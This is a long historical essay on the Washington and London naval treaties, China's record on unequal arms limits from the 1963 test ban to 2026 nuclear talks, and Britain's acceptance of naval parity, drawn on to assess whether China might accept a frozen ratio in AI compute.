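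Kato Tomosaburo led Japan's delegation to the Washington Conference, which opened on 12 November 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, startled the other delegates by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, built or planned, and naming the ships that Britain and Japan should give up. The remaining American, British and Japanese fleets would be in the proportion 10:10:6. Hughes's proposal was close to a frozen ratio because he based it on existing fleets, expecting that countries arguing from their own needs would keep raising them.

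Kato Tomosaburo decided at once that Japan had to accept. He believed that no fleet was adequate without industry behind it, and that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was "the essence of national defence". On 1 December he warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with even less than the 60% it was resisting. Japan would have been worse off with no deal than with the American offer, which is the simplest reason for a weaker state to sign an unequal limit. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American assessment, adds that Japan would have risked diplomatic isolation by staying away from the conference.

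### What American codebreakers read

Hughes knew more about Japan's position than its delegates realised, because an American codebreaking office in New York, nicknamed the Black Chamber, was reading their cables. On 28 November it intercepted one in which Tokyo ranked the terms it would accept. Tokyo told the delegates to aim for 70% but avoid a clash with the Americans and British. If necessary, they could fall back to 65%. Their third position was 60%, provided that Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and that the powers reduced or froze their Pacific defences. The fourth, which Tokyo wanted to avoid, was Hughes's original plan without those conditions.

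Hughes refused to move from 60%, and around 10 December Tokyo gave up on 70%. The final terms closely matched its third position.

Codebreaking was probably only part of the reason Japan accepted its minimum ratio. Markle argues that Hughes had settled on his plan before the conference, and that the decrypted cables mainly confirmed he could hold out for it. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decrypts of "mixed importance" because some were late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. It still concludes that they helped move Japan to its minimum.

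The cables could also mislead a reader. Markle infers from them that the demand for 70% began with the delegation in Washington, but Japanese naval records contradict this. According to Asada, a naval committee had told Kato Tomosaburo in July 1921 that Japan "absolutely requires" 70% or more, and he had ignored it. Someone who read only the cables would have learned the lowest ratio the cabinet would accept without learning how much the navy would resent it. American intelligence about a Chinese negotiating position on compute could have the same gap.

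Herbert Yardley, who had run the Black Chamber, described its work in a 1931 book that sold well abroad. Japanese opponents of the naval treaties could now add that the Americans had been reading Japan's instructions.

### The Mutsu and the Pacific bases

Japan got two concessions in return for accepting 60%. One was permission to keep the battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren's donations had helped pay for. American experts considered the ship unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it, while the Japanese said it was already in service. Japan gave up an older battleship instead. To preserve the ratio, the Americans finished two more battleships and the British built two new ones. If China insisted on keeping a particular data centre, negotiators could similarly raise both countries' compute quotas in proportion.

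The other concession was about bases, which Kato Tomosaburo thought mattered more than a few points in the tonnage ratio. In Article XIX of the treaty, the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii, Singapore or the main islands of Japan. An American fleet would therefore have to fight thousands of miles from its nearest major base.

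Limiting American bases in the Philippines and Guam made a 60% fleet safer for Japan. Suppose that without forward bases the Americans needed 1.75 times Japan's tonnage to win (an invented figure), instead of 1.5 times. The smallest Japanese fleet that could hold them off would then fall from 67% of American tonnage to 57%. Kato Tomosaburo told his government that the terms for the Philippines and Guam were "very advantageous to the national defence of Japan".

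The United States gave up little by making this concession. Two senators on its delegation had said that Congress would never pay for the bases. The General Board, a group of senior American naval officers, wanted twice Japan's tonnage and strong defences at Manila and Guam, but Hughes did not follow its advice.

Even so, vague wording almost undid the bargain. On 15 December the three powers announced that the fortification ban would not apply to "the islands composing Japan proper", but they did not list those islands. They then argued for weeks over whether Japan could fortify the Bonin Islands and Amami-Oshima. Kato Tomosaburo warned Tokyo that if the ban fell through, Japan's acceptance of the 60% ratio would in theory lapse too. The final treaty included both places among those Japan could not fortify further.

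### An agreement the navy never accepted

Prime Minister Hara Kei had chosen Kato Tomosaburo to lead the delegation because he thought nobody else could restrain the navy. Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, tried to bypass his chief by ordering a telegraph officer to send his objections to Tokyo. But Kato Tomosaburo had already secured the support of the government and of Admiral Togo, the victor of Tsushima. On the day Japan accepted 60%, Kato Kanji shouted with tears in his eyes that "war with America starts now".

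Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and died of cancer fourteen months later. He had hoped to let civilians serve as navy minister so that an admiral would not have to impose limits on his own service, but the plan failed. The navy was dismissing staff, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one.

In February 1923 Japan adopted a defence policy that reflected the views of Kato Kanji, by then vice-chief of the Naval General Staff. It named the United States as the main potential enemy of both the army and the navy, and called a clash inevitable "sooner or later". Kato Tomosaburo, already ill, reluctantly consented. Historians call Kato Kanji's followers the fleet faction. They call the officers who defended the agreements, many of them in the Navy Ministry, the treaty faction.

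The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the three navies began to compete in those. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Japanese and British delegates worked out a compromise that would have given Japan 65% in cruisers and destroyers, or 68.7% with submarines included. The vice-minister of the navy, Osumi Mineo, rejected it because it fell short of 70%. The conference failed anyway, because the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers.

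The Japanese delegates at Geneva thought even 62% or 63% would be worth accepting, because it would get rid of the 60% ratio. The extra points would have made little difference in a battle. Even officers who favoured limits had apparently come to dislike the number itself, and a published compute ratio could come to be disliked in the same way.

Kato Tomosaburo's reasoning still had supporters. In 1928 a naval committee reported that the Washington treaty was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, because it limited two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. But the same committee called a 70% ratio in cruisers, destroyers and submarines absolutely necessary.

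### The London treaty of 1930

The powers met again in London in January 1930 to limit these smaller warships. The Japanese navy wanted 70% of American tonnage overall, 70% in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. It planned to use the heavy cruisers and submarines to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. The treaty of 22 April almost met the first demand but not the other two:

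| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers. Japan would therefore have about 72% of American strength in heavy cruisers in 1935 and a declining share after that, according to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute.

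Wakatsuki Reijiro, the former prime minister who led the delegation, thought Japan had got essentially what it wanted. His naval advisers thought it had got only the least important of its demands. Equality in submarines, though apparently generous, meant giving up a third of the tonnage Japan would soon have. Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit a finance ministry official who kept talking about costs. Wakatsuki tried to hide his telegrams from the admirals by sending them through Japan's ambassador in London, but the navy's codebreakers read them.

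Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States. On 27 March 1930 Emperor Hirohito told him to make every effort to conclude the London Naval Treaty quickly, and Hamaguchi overruled the Naval General Staff.

This caused a constitutional crisis. Under the Japanese constitution, the emperor had supreme command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff could advise him without going through the cabinet. Although the emperor himself had asked for the treaty, its opponents claimed that the size of the fleet came under his supreme command, so Hamaguchi could not settle it against the Naval General Staff's advice. The treaty's supporters replied that the size of the fleet was a political question about the budget, and therefore a matter for the cabinet.

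Hamaguchi won the argument and ratified the treaty that autumn. In November a nationalist shot him at a Tokyo railway station, and he died the following year. The navy had already begun planning its exit from the treaty. In July 1930 a council of senior officers had told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the treaty after it expired in 1936. The treaty's opponents therefore had a date to work towards.

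### How Japan left the naval treaties

Osumi, who had rejected the Geneva compromise, became navy minister in 1933. He forced out or prematurely retired several of the most capable admirals in the treaty faction, in what historians call the Osumi purge.

In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for the American, British and Japanese navies. Hiroshi Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, said that Japan would discard half its navy in return, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered that America stood for equality of security, not equality of armaments. The United States had coasts on two oceans and Britain had an empire to defend, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. Equal limits would therefore have made Japan the strongest naval power there.

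On 29 December 1934 the Japanese ambassador, Saito, gave US Secretary of State Hull formal notice that Japan would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Tokyo had asked the other powers to give notice together with Japan, but they had all refused.

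Japan had the right to withdraw, since Article 23 allowed any member to do so with two years' notice. According to an American telegram published by the U.S. State Department, the withdrawal was legal, but Japan had illegally broken a separate treaty on China. The three navies met again in London in December 1935. The Americans and British rejected the common upper limit, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that few people seemed alarmed, because American and British leaders were sure they could win a naval race.

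### Why Japan changed its mind

Japan's aims in China had grown by 1934. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan had left the League of Nations. Two days before the notice, Grew (1934) warned in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that many Japanese officers and nationalists hoped to dominate China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies step by step. They would want a navy strong enough to keep the United States from interfering.

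But the invasion of Manchuria cannot explain why the navy opposed the ratio. The navy had called 70% indispensable ten years before the invasion, and its leaders told the emperor more than a year before it that they opposed renewing the London treaty. The events of the early 1930s better explain why civilians stopped resisting the navy. In May 1932, for example, young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi.

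A second explanation is wounded status. Oh (2025) summarises Steven Ward's argument that a fixed racial hierarchy among nations can strengthen those in a rising power who want a more aggressive foreign policy. The 1923 defence policy included a complaint about American discrimination against Japanese immigrants. In February 1930 Kato Kanji wrote that the real issue was "no longer our naval power per se but our national prestige".

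The demand for a common upper limit also fits this explanation, because Japan probably could not have filled the quota it asked for. The army and navy were already taking about 47% of the national budget, and Grew doubted that Japan could afford to match the American fleet. But equal limits would also have had military value, and for most of the period the navy had asked for a 70% ratio, which it derived from its war plans.

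Naval officers also had careers to protect, and limits meant fewer ships to command. Three of the officers involved in the 1932 murder came from the Naval Academy classes most affected by the cuts. The navy also campaigned publicly against limits. *Return to great power competition* describes how friendly journalists argued each faction's case in the 1920s, and how the navy began to address the public directly in 1933. The navy therefore helped create the popular anger at the ratios, which makes that anger weaker evidence of national humiliation. But career interests cannot fully explain the opposition to limits, because the officers of the treaty faction belonged to the same service and defended the limits anyway.

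The United States helped the fleet faction's case by not building all the ships it was allowed. In the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first funded only two. By 1930, according to Kato Kanji, Japan had 74% of American strength in cruisers, destroyers and submarines together, and over 80% in heavy cruisers. The 60% offered in 1921 had been better than what Japan expected from a race, but by 1930, 60% in heavy cruisers was less than Japan already had. Hughes had insisted that the United States build up to its limits, and he blamed its failure to do so for the trouble at later conferences.

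Grew thought that Japan had based its whole naval policy on the belief that the Americans would never build up to treaty strength. He predicted that Japan would seek a compromise once they did, and that it would "under no circumstances" start a race. American neglect had probably made the Japanese navy more confident, but Japan still left the treaty system after President Roosevelt began a large building programme in 1933 and Congress approved more than a hundred ships in 1934.

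The navy's hostility to the ratio hardly changed between 1921 and 1936, so Japan's shift from accepting the ratio to rejecting it depended mostly on who could overrule the navy. In 1921 a respected admiral was willing to do so. In 1930 a civilian prime minister did so with the emperor's help, and an assassin shot him. By 1934 Osumi had removed the officers who might have supported another attempt. The economic argument for limits had also weakened. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that governments in the 1920s expected cuts in military spending to bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they saw that building warships could revive an economy.

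### Battleships and chips compared

Kato Tomosaburo's reasoning would suit a Chinese leader who believed the American forecasts of chip production and therefore saw a frozen ratio as a gain. But Japan's signature is weak evidence that Beijing would sign, because Japan had far less reason than China has to hope that it could catch up. Japan's economy was perhaps a fifth the size of America's, and battleships depended on steel, shipyards and money. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and its companies may learn to make the machines and memory chips they now lack.

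Japan also accepted a much smaller inequality than a frozen compute ratio would impose on China. Japan got 60% of its rival's tonnage in 1922, while China would get about 10% of its rival's compute. Even Plan A's ratio would give China 57%, slightly less than Japan got.

Above all, distance helped Japan make up for its smaller fleet. An American battleship lost much of its value on a long voyage without bases. By limiting American bases in the western Pacific, Article XIX could leave Japan dominant in its own waters while the United States kept a larger navy. AI does not weaken with distance. A model running in Virginia can look for flaws in Chinese software about as well as one in Taiwan. Moving American data centres away from China would not make China safer, so Washington would have to offer some other protection to get China to accept a smaller quota.

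Chinese leaders might find it easier to keep such a bargain than Japan's leaders did, because the Communist Party controls the armed forces and no general staff has a constitutional right to defy the Party. But an unequal quota could still divide the leadership. Kato Tomosaburo died within two years of signing the Washington treaty. If the Chinese leader who signed a quota also died, or lost power, a successor could blame him for it and withdraw.

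## China's record on arms limits that would freeze a weaker position

The People's Republic of China has never signed an arms treaty that sets one country a lower limit than its rivals, as Japan did in 1922. It has signed treaties that apply the same rule to everyone, and an agreement with its northern neighbours that set equal troop ceilings. It has refused to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal while the United States and Russia have far larger ones.

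| Proposal | Did it ask China to accept less? | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Same rule for all, but China had not yet tested a bomb | Refused |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Same rule for all, but the United States had tested over 20 times as often | Signed |
| Border troop ceilings, 1997 | No, the ceilings were equal | Signed |
| End to making fissile material for weapons, since the 1990s | Same rule for all, but American stocks are far larger | Supports it in principle, on conditions |
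| Three-way nuclear talks, 2019–2020 | Probably, though Washington named no ratio | Refused |
| Three-way nuclear talks, 2025–2026 | Probably, though Washington named no ratio | Refused to negotiate limits, agreed to discuss risks |

### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they could still test underground. China had no bomb yet and had lost Soviet help with its nuclear programme in 1959. The simplest way for China to test a first device was above ground.

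The treaty placed the same obligation on every country, but the United States had already carried out about 300 tests. Nobody offered China anything in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. On 31 July the Chinese government instead proposed a world summit on destroying all nuclear weapons, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recounts in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*. Under the proposal, printed in Peking Review (1963), every country would promise not to use, make, trade or test them. This would have made China equal to the United States, because neither would have had any nuclear weapons. Beijing gave up nothing by proposing this, since China had no weapons to destroy and the nuclear powers were never likely to agree.

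China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964. In a statement that day, published as *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), the Chinese government called the test ban "a big fraud" and an attempt to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly" of the three powers. China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980.

A country that is behind may therefore object to an equal rule if its rivals have already done what the rule forbids. China could object to a cap on AI training runs for the same reason if American companies kept the models they had trained above the cap and Chinese companies had none as good.

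### Why China signed in 1996

Three decades later, China agreed to stop nuclear testing. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, ran from January 1994 to August 1996. China signed that September and was the second country to do so, after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe this as the first time China joined a multilateral agreement to cap its weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions.

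The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty preserved an American advantage in knowledge, although it does not limit how many warheads a country may have. The United States had tested more than 1,000 times and China 45 times, so American designers had far more data for checking computer simulations of warheads. Chinese weapons scientists had deep reservations about signing. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and it has not entered into force, but both say they have kept to a moratorium on testing.

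China may have signed because it had finished the tests it most needed. When Beijing announced its moratorium in July 1996, it said it had built an effective nuclear force for self-defence, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), noted that better missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than better warheads. In a 1999 opinion column in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, the writer suspected that Beijing expected a technical substitute for testing, but could not identify it.

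Japan also applied financial pressure by suspending its grants to China in 1995 in protest at the tests. Some analysts thought Beijing called off a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. After China signed, the two governments negotiated about $5.3 billion in loans, and Japan announced in March 1997 that the grants would resume. The money Japan withheld was a small part of its total aid, most of which came as loans that Tokyo had never stopped. The prospect of losing those loans may still have influenced Beijing.

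Gill and Medeiros give more weight to China's image. Beijing was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only nuclear power still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about the test site near their borders. Most developing countries, whose interests China claimed to defend, wanted the treaty. China had also called for the abolition of nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so blocking a ban on testing them would have been awkward. Zou Yunhua, a Chinese arms control specialist, gives a similar account in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. Zou writes that Beijing suspended testing partly to show that it was adapting to a world trend toward cooperation and nuclear reductions.

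The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston also emphasises image in *Social States* (2008). He argues that no reward or threat was large enough to explain why China signed, and that Chinese leaders wanted to avoid the disgrace of obstructing such a widely supported treaty. Johnston had earlier distinguished learning, in which a government comes to believe that limits make it safer, from adaptation, in which it changes its tactics but keeps its old aims. He found more adaptation than learning in Chinese policy up to the mid-1990s. In *Reluctant Restraint*, his 2007 book on China's nuclear and missile exports, Evan Medeiros saw somewhat more learning. He argued that American pressure mattered a great deal, but that years of negotiation also produced Chinese specialists and offices that favoured restraint.

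The timing suggests that image and military need both mattered. Beijing kept testing through years of criticism after most of the others had stopped, and held its last test on 29 July 1996, the day of its moratorium statement. A government concerned only with its image would have stopped sooner. But if Beijing simply had no more use for tests, it could have stopped without promising to stop permanently, especially when its own scientists objected.

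China also wanted inspections of suspected test sites to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 members, but settled for 30. A similar rule in a compute treaty would make surprise inspections of data centres harder, though it would protect both countries' secrets.

### Equal troop ceilings on the northern border

China accepted numerical limits on its border forces in April 1997, when it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The agreement treated the four former Soviet states as one side. Each side could keep up to 130,400 troops within 100 kilometres of the border, with further ceilings on weapons such as tanks. The parties agreed to exchange data and allow inspections. The agreement did not cover their nuclear forces.

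Russia had far more nuclear weapons than China, but its economy had collapsed and was less than half the size of China's. Its forces along the border were no longer the threat that the Soviet army had been. China gained a legal limit on the return of such forces without having to accept a lower number in exchange. Distance also helped China, as it had helped Japan in 1922, because much of Russia's Far Eastern population and its main railway lie close to the border, while China could station most of its army farther back.

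This is the best evidence that Beijing will sign numerical limits and let foreign inspectors count its forces. But the ceilings were equal and the main rival was poorer than China, and neither would be true of a 10:1 compute quota.

### Fissile material and existing stocks

A ban on making fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, would be harder on China than the test ban. It would leave existing stocks alone unless the parties agreed to reduce them. Outside experts estimate that China has about 3 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, while the United States has about 38 tonnes, excluding what it has declared surplus. The ban would therefore freeze a US advantage of about 13 to 1.

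China's 3 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 600 to 750 warheads, at 4 or 5 kilograms each. China already has about 620 warheads, so a production cut-off that took effect now could soon stop its build-up. It would change little for the United States, which has plutonium to spare.

The other four recognised nuclear powers have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. China has not, though experts think it stopped around 1990 and may since have resumed. China officially supports a treaty banning this production. In November 2025 its State Council Information Office set out the conditions in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The negotiations must take place in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva, and include "all key stakeholders". The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked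 these negotiations for years. China can therefore support the treaty without expecting to have to sign it soon.

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, proposed that the United States and China declare a bilateral cut-off in fissile material production. China could still make plutonium for power stations under international inspection. The two countries would exchange confidential figures on their stocks and discuss ways to build confidence. Acton and colleagues concede that Washington cannot force Beijing to negotiate and would also have to address Chinese fears, such as that American missile defences could stop a Chinese retaliation.

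### Invitations to three-way talks

In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing China to join the United States and Russia in talks on a new nuclear treaty. China refused. American officials still met with Russia in Vienna in June 2020, and placed Chinese flags in front of empty seats.

The next month Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would be happy to join if the United States came down to its level, but added that he knew this would not happen. By SIPRI's estimates, the United States then had about 5,800 warheads and China about 320, so parity on Fu's terms would have required Washington to give up more than nine-tenths of its arsenal while China cut nothing.

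Beijing's conditions for joining nuclear arms limits have changed over time. Gill and Medeiros note that in the early 1980s China said it would consider joining once the two superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, without giving a figure. The American and Russian arsenals have now fallen by more than three-quarters from their early-1980s levels, and China still has not joined. A compute negotiator could reasonably worry that Beijing would raise its demands again after the United States had met them.

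Refusing to join arms limits has so far worked well for China. If the three countries had frozen their arsenals in 2020, the American lead over China would have stayed at 18:1. By January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to SIPRI figures reported in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). The American lead had shrunk to about 8:1, mostly because China had built more. Like the Soviet Union when it refused a missile freeze in 1964, China was behind, expected its arsenal to grow, and did better by waiting.

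### What the 2025 white paper asks for

According to the white paper, China keeps its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security". China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to compete with another country in nuclear spending or numbers. It also says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm, through deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, and that all nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government does not say how deep the cuts must be or when conditions would be ripe.

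The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) points out that Beijing's policy paper does little to explain China's large build-up. Beijing lists the abilities it is improving, including early warning, rapid response and getting missiles through defences. It blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for developing a global missile defence. If American defences could stop more Chinese missiles, China would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating, so its "minimum" force can grow without any change in doctrine.

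*Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) traces this approach to China's position as the weaker party. Wu argues that in arms control China has tried to protect its military modernisation, put new capabilities ahead of reassuring rivals, and kept a high level of secrecy. He expects China's growing arsenal to strain this tradition. An unequal compute quota would conflict with all three aims, because it would slow modernisation, reassure Washington and require openness.

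In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, argues that China wants to displace the United States as the leading power and that its nuclear build-up serves this goal. If so, no ratio short of Chinese superiority would satisfy Beijing for long. China's build-up since 2020 and its shifting conditions fit this view better than its earlier restraint does. Johnston estimated in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996) that China had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear forces, but China used little of that capacity over the next two decades. Chinese aims may have changed under Xi, or the growth of American missile defences and precision weapons may have changed what the same aims required.

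### After the last US-Russian limits expired

Trump renewed the invitation in 2025, and in August the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. That day, spokesman Lin Jian said China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage", according to Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*. Trump had not accepted a Russian offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year. He called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

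Later that month, in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen (2026), said that disarmament was "not a mere game of numbers". He proposed that all nuclear powers promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and said the promise could be legally binding if Washington doubted it. China had submitted a draft treaty of this kind in 1994. Such a treaty would leave China's arsenal untouched but rule out the threat of American first use, on which US allies rely, so the proposal is also a bid for advantage.

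The two governments were arguing about the test ban at the same time. According to the Star Tribune, an American official said seismic signals pointed to a Chinese nuclear explosion. The official also said China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to its test site as those near the American site in Nevada. Shen called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. Even a treaty with one simple rule can produce this kind of dispute if the parties lack good access to each other's sites.

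Beijing's tone was less consistent that autumn. On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington said arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions and respected China's key interests (Sputnik, *中國駐美使館：對與美討論軍控持開放態度，但需美方創造條件*, 2026). The next day the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (孟, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if Beijing distinguishes between talking about risks and negotiating cuts.

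China made that distinction in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no limits on weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

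That morning Trump had told Fox News what China wanted in return for halting its build-up. In his account, the Chinese asked, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" Trump said this would be hard for him to do. If he described the request accurately, Beijing had named a price for accepting a lower number than its rival:

| Situation | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
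| Freeze in 2020 | 5,800 | 320 | 18:1 |
| Freeze in January 2026 | 5,042 | 620 | 8:1 |
| Chinese halt and a US cut of 2,000 | 3,042 | 620 | 5:1 |
| Fu Cong's terms, at the January 2026 level | 620 | 620 | 1:1 |

The American total includes more than 1,000 retired warheads. If the 2,000 had to come from the roughly 3,700 that American forces could still use, the final ratio would be below 3:1. Either result would leave China with fewer warheads than the United States, but Fu's terms would not.

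This is the most direct sign so far that Beijing might agree to an unequal number. But it rests on a remark by Trump, who was paraphrasing, and no Chinese official has confirmed it. Beijing may also have expected him to refuse, as Fu expected in 2020. A cut of 2,000 would remove about 40% of the American arsenal. A 40% cut in compute would take the United States from 100 units to 60, leaving it with a 6:1 lead over China's 10.

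### From warheads to chips

China's past tolerance of a large gap in warheads doesn't show that it would accept a 10:1 gap in compute. In the early 1980s the United States had about 100 times as many warheads as China, but a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, and no comparable threshold is known for compute. China also never promised to stay behind in warheads, so it could build more when it felt less safe, as it did after 2020. A compute quota would stop it from responding that way.

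A limit on AI chips would also hold back Chinese companies, which keeping few warheads did not do. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect independent, cutting-edge AI to be essential to any great power, both economically and militarily. In the white paper, Beijing objects to countries that use non-proliferation as a reason to restrict the peaceful use of technology. It would probably object to a low compute quota on the same grounds.

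China's record on chemical weapons inspections is more encouraging. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons everywhere, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. According to the white paper, China has received more inspections than any other member. Beijing will therefore let foreigners into commercial plants if other countries accept the same rule. However, the convention does not limit the size of China's chemical industry, and a chemical plant probably holds fewer secrets about the rest of the country than a data centre does.

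Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, think that Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down, and because it intends to cheat. Their evidence for the claim about cheating is China's conduct in trade and German and Soviet treaty violations, not Chinese violations of arms treaties. Their argument about slowing others is stronger. China has resisted nuclear limits that would stop its own growth, but equal quotas well above its present stock would restrict the United States first. Beijing could therefore reject a frozen ratio and still welcome parity.

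Since the 1990s, China has accepted limits on what countries may do more readily than limits on how much they may have, at least when the other side was richer. It gave up nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and in 1998 it agreed with the United States that neither would aim nuclear weapons at the other. The only numerical limits it accepted in these cases were the equal ceilings on its northern border. This record is a further reason to expect Beijing to prefer a cap on training runs to a quota of chips. The timing of its signature of the test ban in 1996 suggests that it would want Chinese developers to reach the level they need before it agrees to a cap.

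The outside pressure China faced over nuclear testing in 1996 would be hard to repeat. Developing countries wanted an end to nuclear tests, but many of them now want more computing power, and China presents itself as their supplier. Japan can no longer use aid to influence China, whose economy is now several times the size of its own. China would also not be the only country resisting limits, since Trump opposes robust regulation of AI as well. Chinese leaders would therefore have less reason to fear disgrace for refusing a compute quota than they had for refusing to stop testing.

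## Leading powers that accepted parity: Britain in 1922 and the United States in SALT

Both the United States and China would have to sign a compute agreement, and parity would require the United States to give up a large lead. Britain accepted parity in 1922, when it agreed that the American battle fleet could equal its own. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in the 1970s, the United States accepted lower limits than the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, and then equal limits on missiles and bombers. But both Britain and the United States had already lost most or all of their numerical lead when they signed.

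### Why Britain could not keep its lead

From 1889 Britain aimed to have a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined, a policy called the two-power standard. German shipbuilding made this too expensive. In 1912 the government settled for a 60% lead over Germany in modern battleships, and in March 1920 it told Parliament that the navy should be no weaker than any other. The German fleet was gone by then, so Britain's main naval rival was the United States. Britain had therefore accepted parity in principle before the Washington Conference opened in November 1921.

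Britain accepted parity mainly because it was short of money. The First World War had increased its national debt more than tenfold, and it owed the American government over $4 billion. A recession was forcing deep budget cuts. The United States was building most of the sixteen battleships and battlecruisers that Congress had authorised in 1916, and President Wilson's later plans would have given it fifty modern battleships. Britain had not begun a capital ship since 1916. In 1921 it ordered four battlecruisers, with four battleships to follow, but it could hardly afford them, and American industry could have outbuilt Britain.

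Congress had turned against Wilson's naval plans, so the Americans might have stopped building warships anyway, but British ministers could not count on that. They also thought war with the United States very unlikely, which made parity less dangerous than it would have been with Germany.

The treaty gave both countries the same eventual limit of 525,000 tons, but Britain did not have to meet it immediately. Because its ships were older, it could at first keep 22 of them, totalling 580,450 tons, while the United States kept 18, totalling 500,650 tons. The fleets would become equal as the two navies replaced old ships. A compute treaty could phase in parity similarly by letting American companies use their existing chips until they wore out.

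Britain accepted parity only in the warships it could least afford to race in, which did not include cruisers, the smaller ships that protected its trade. For cruisers, it proposed 450,000 tons for itself, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan. The conference could not agree, so the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number.

### The 1927 dispute over cruisers

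American, British and Japanese delegates met in Geneva in June 1927 to limit cruisers. Britain was now willing to accept equality with the United States, but the two navies needed different ships. The Americans had few overseas bases and wanted 25 cruisers of the maximum size, which could cross an ocean and fight at the other end. The British had bases around the world and long trade routes to guard, so they wanted 70 cruisers, many of them smaller.

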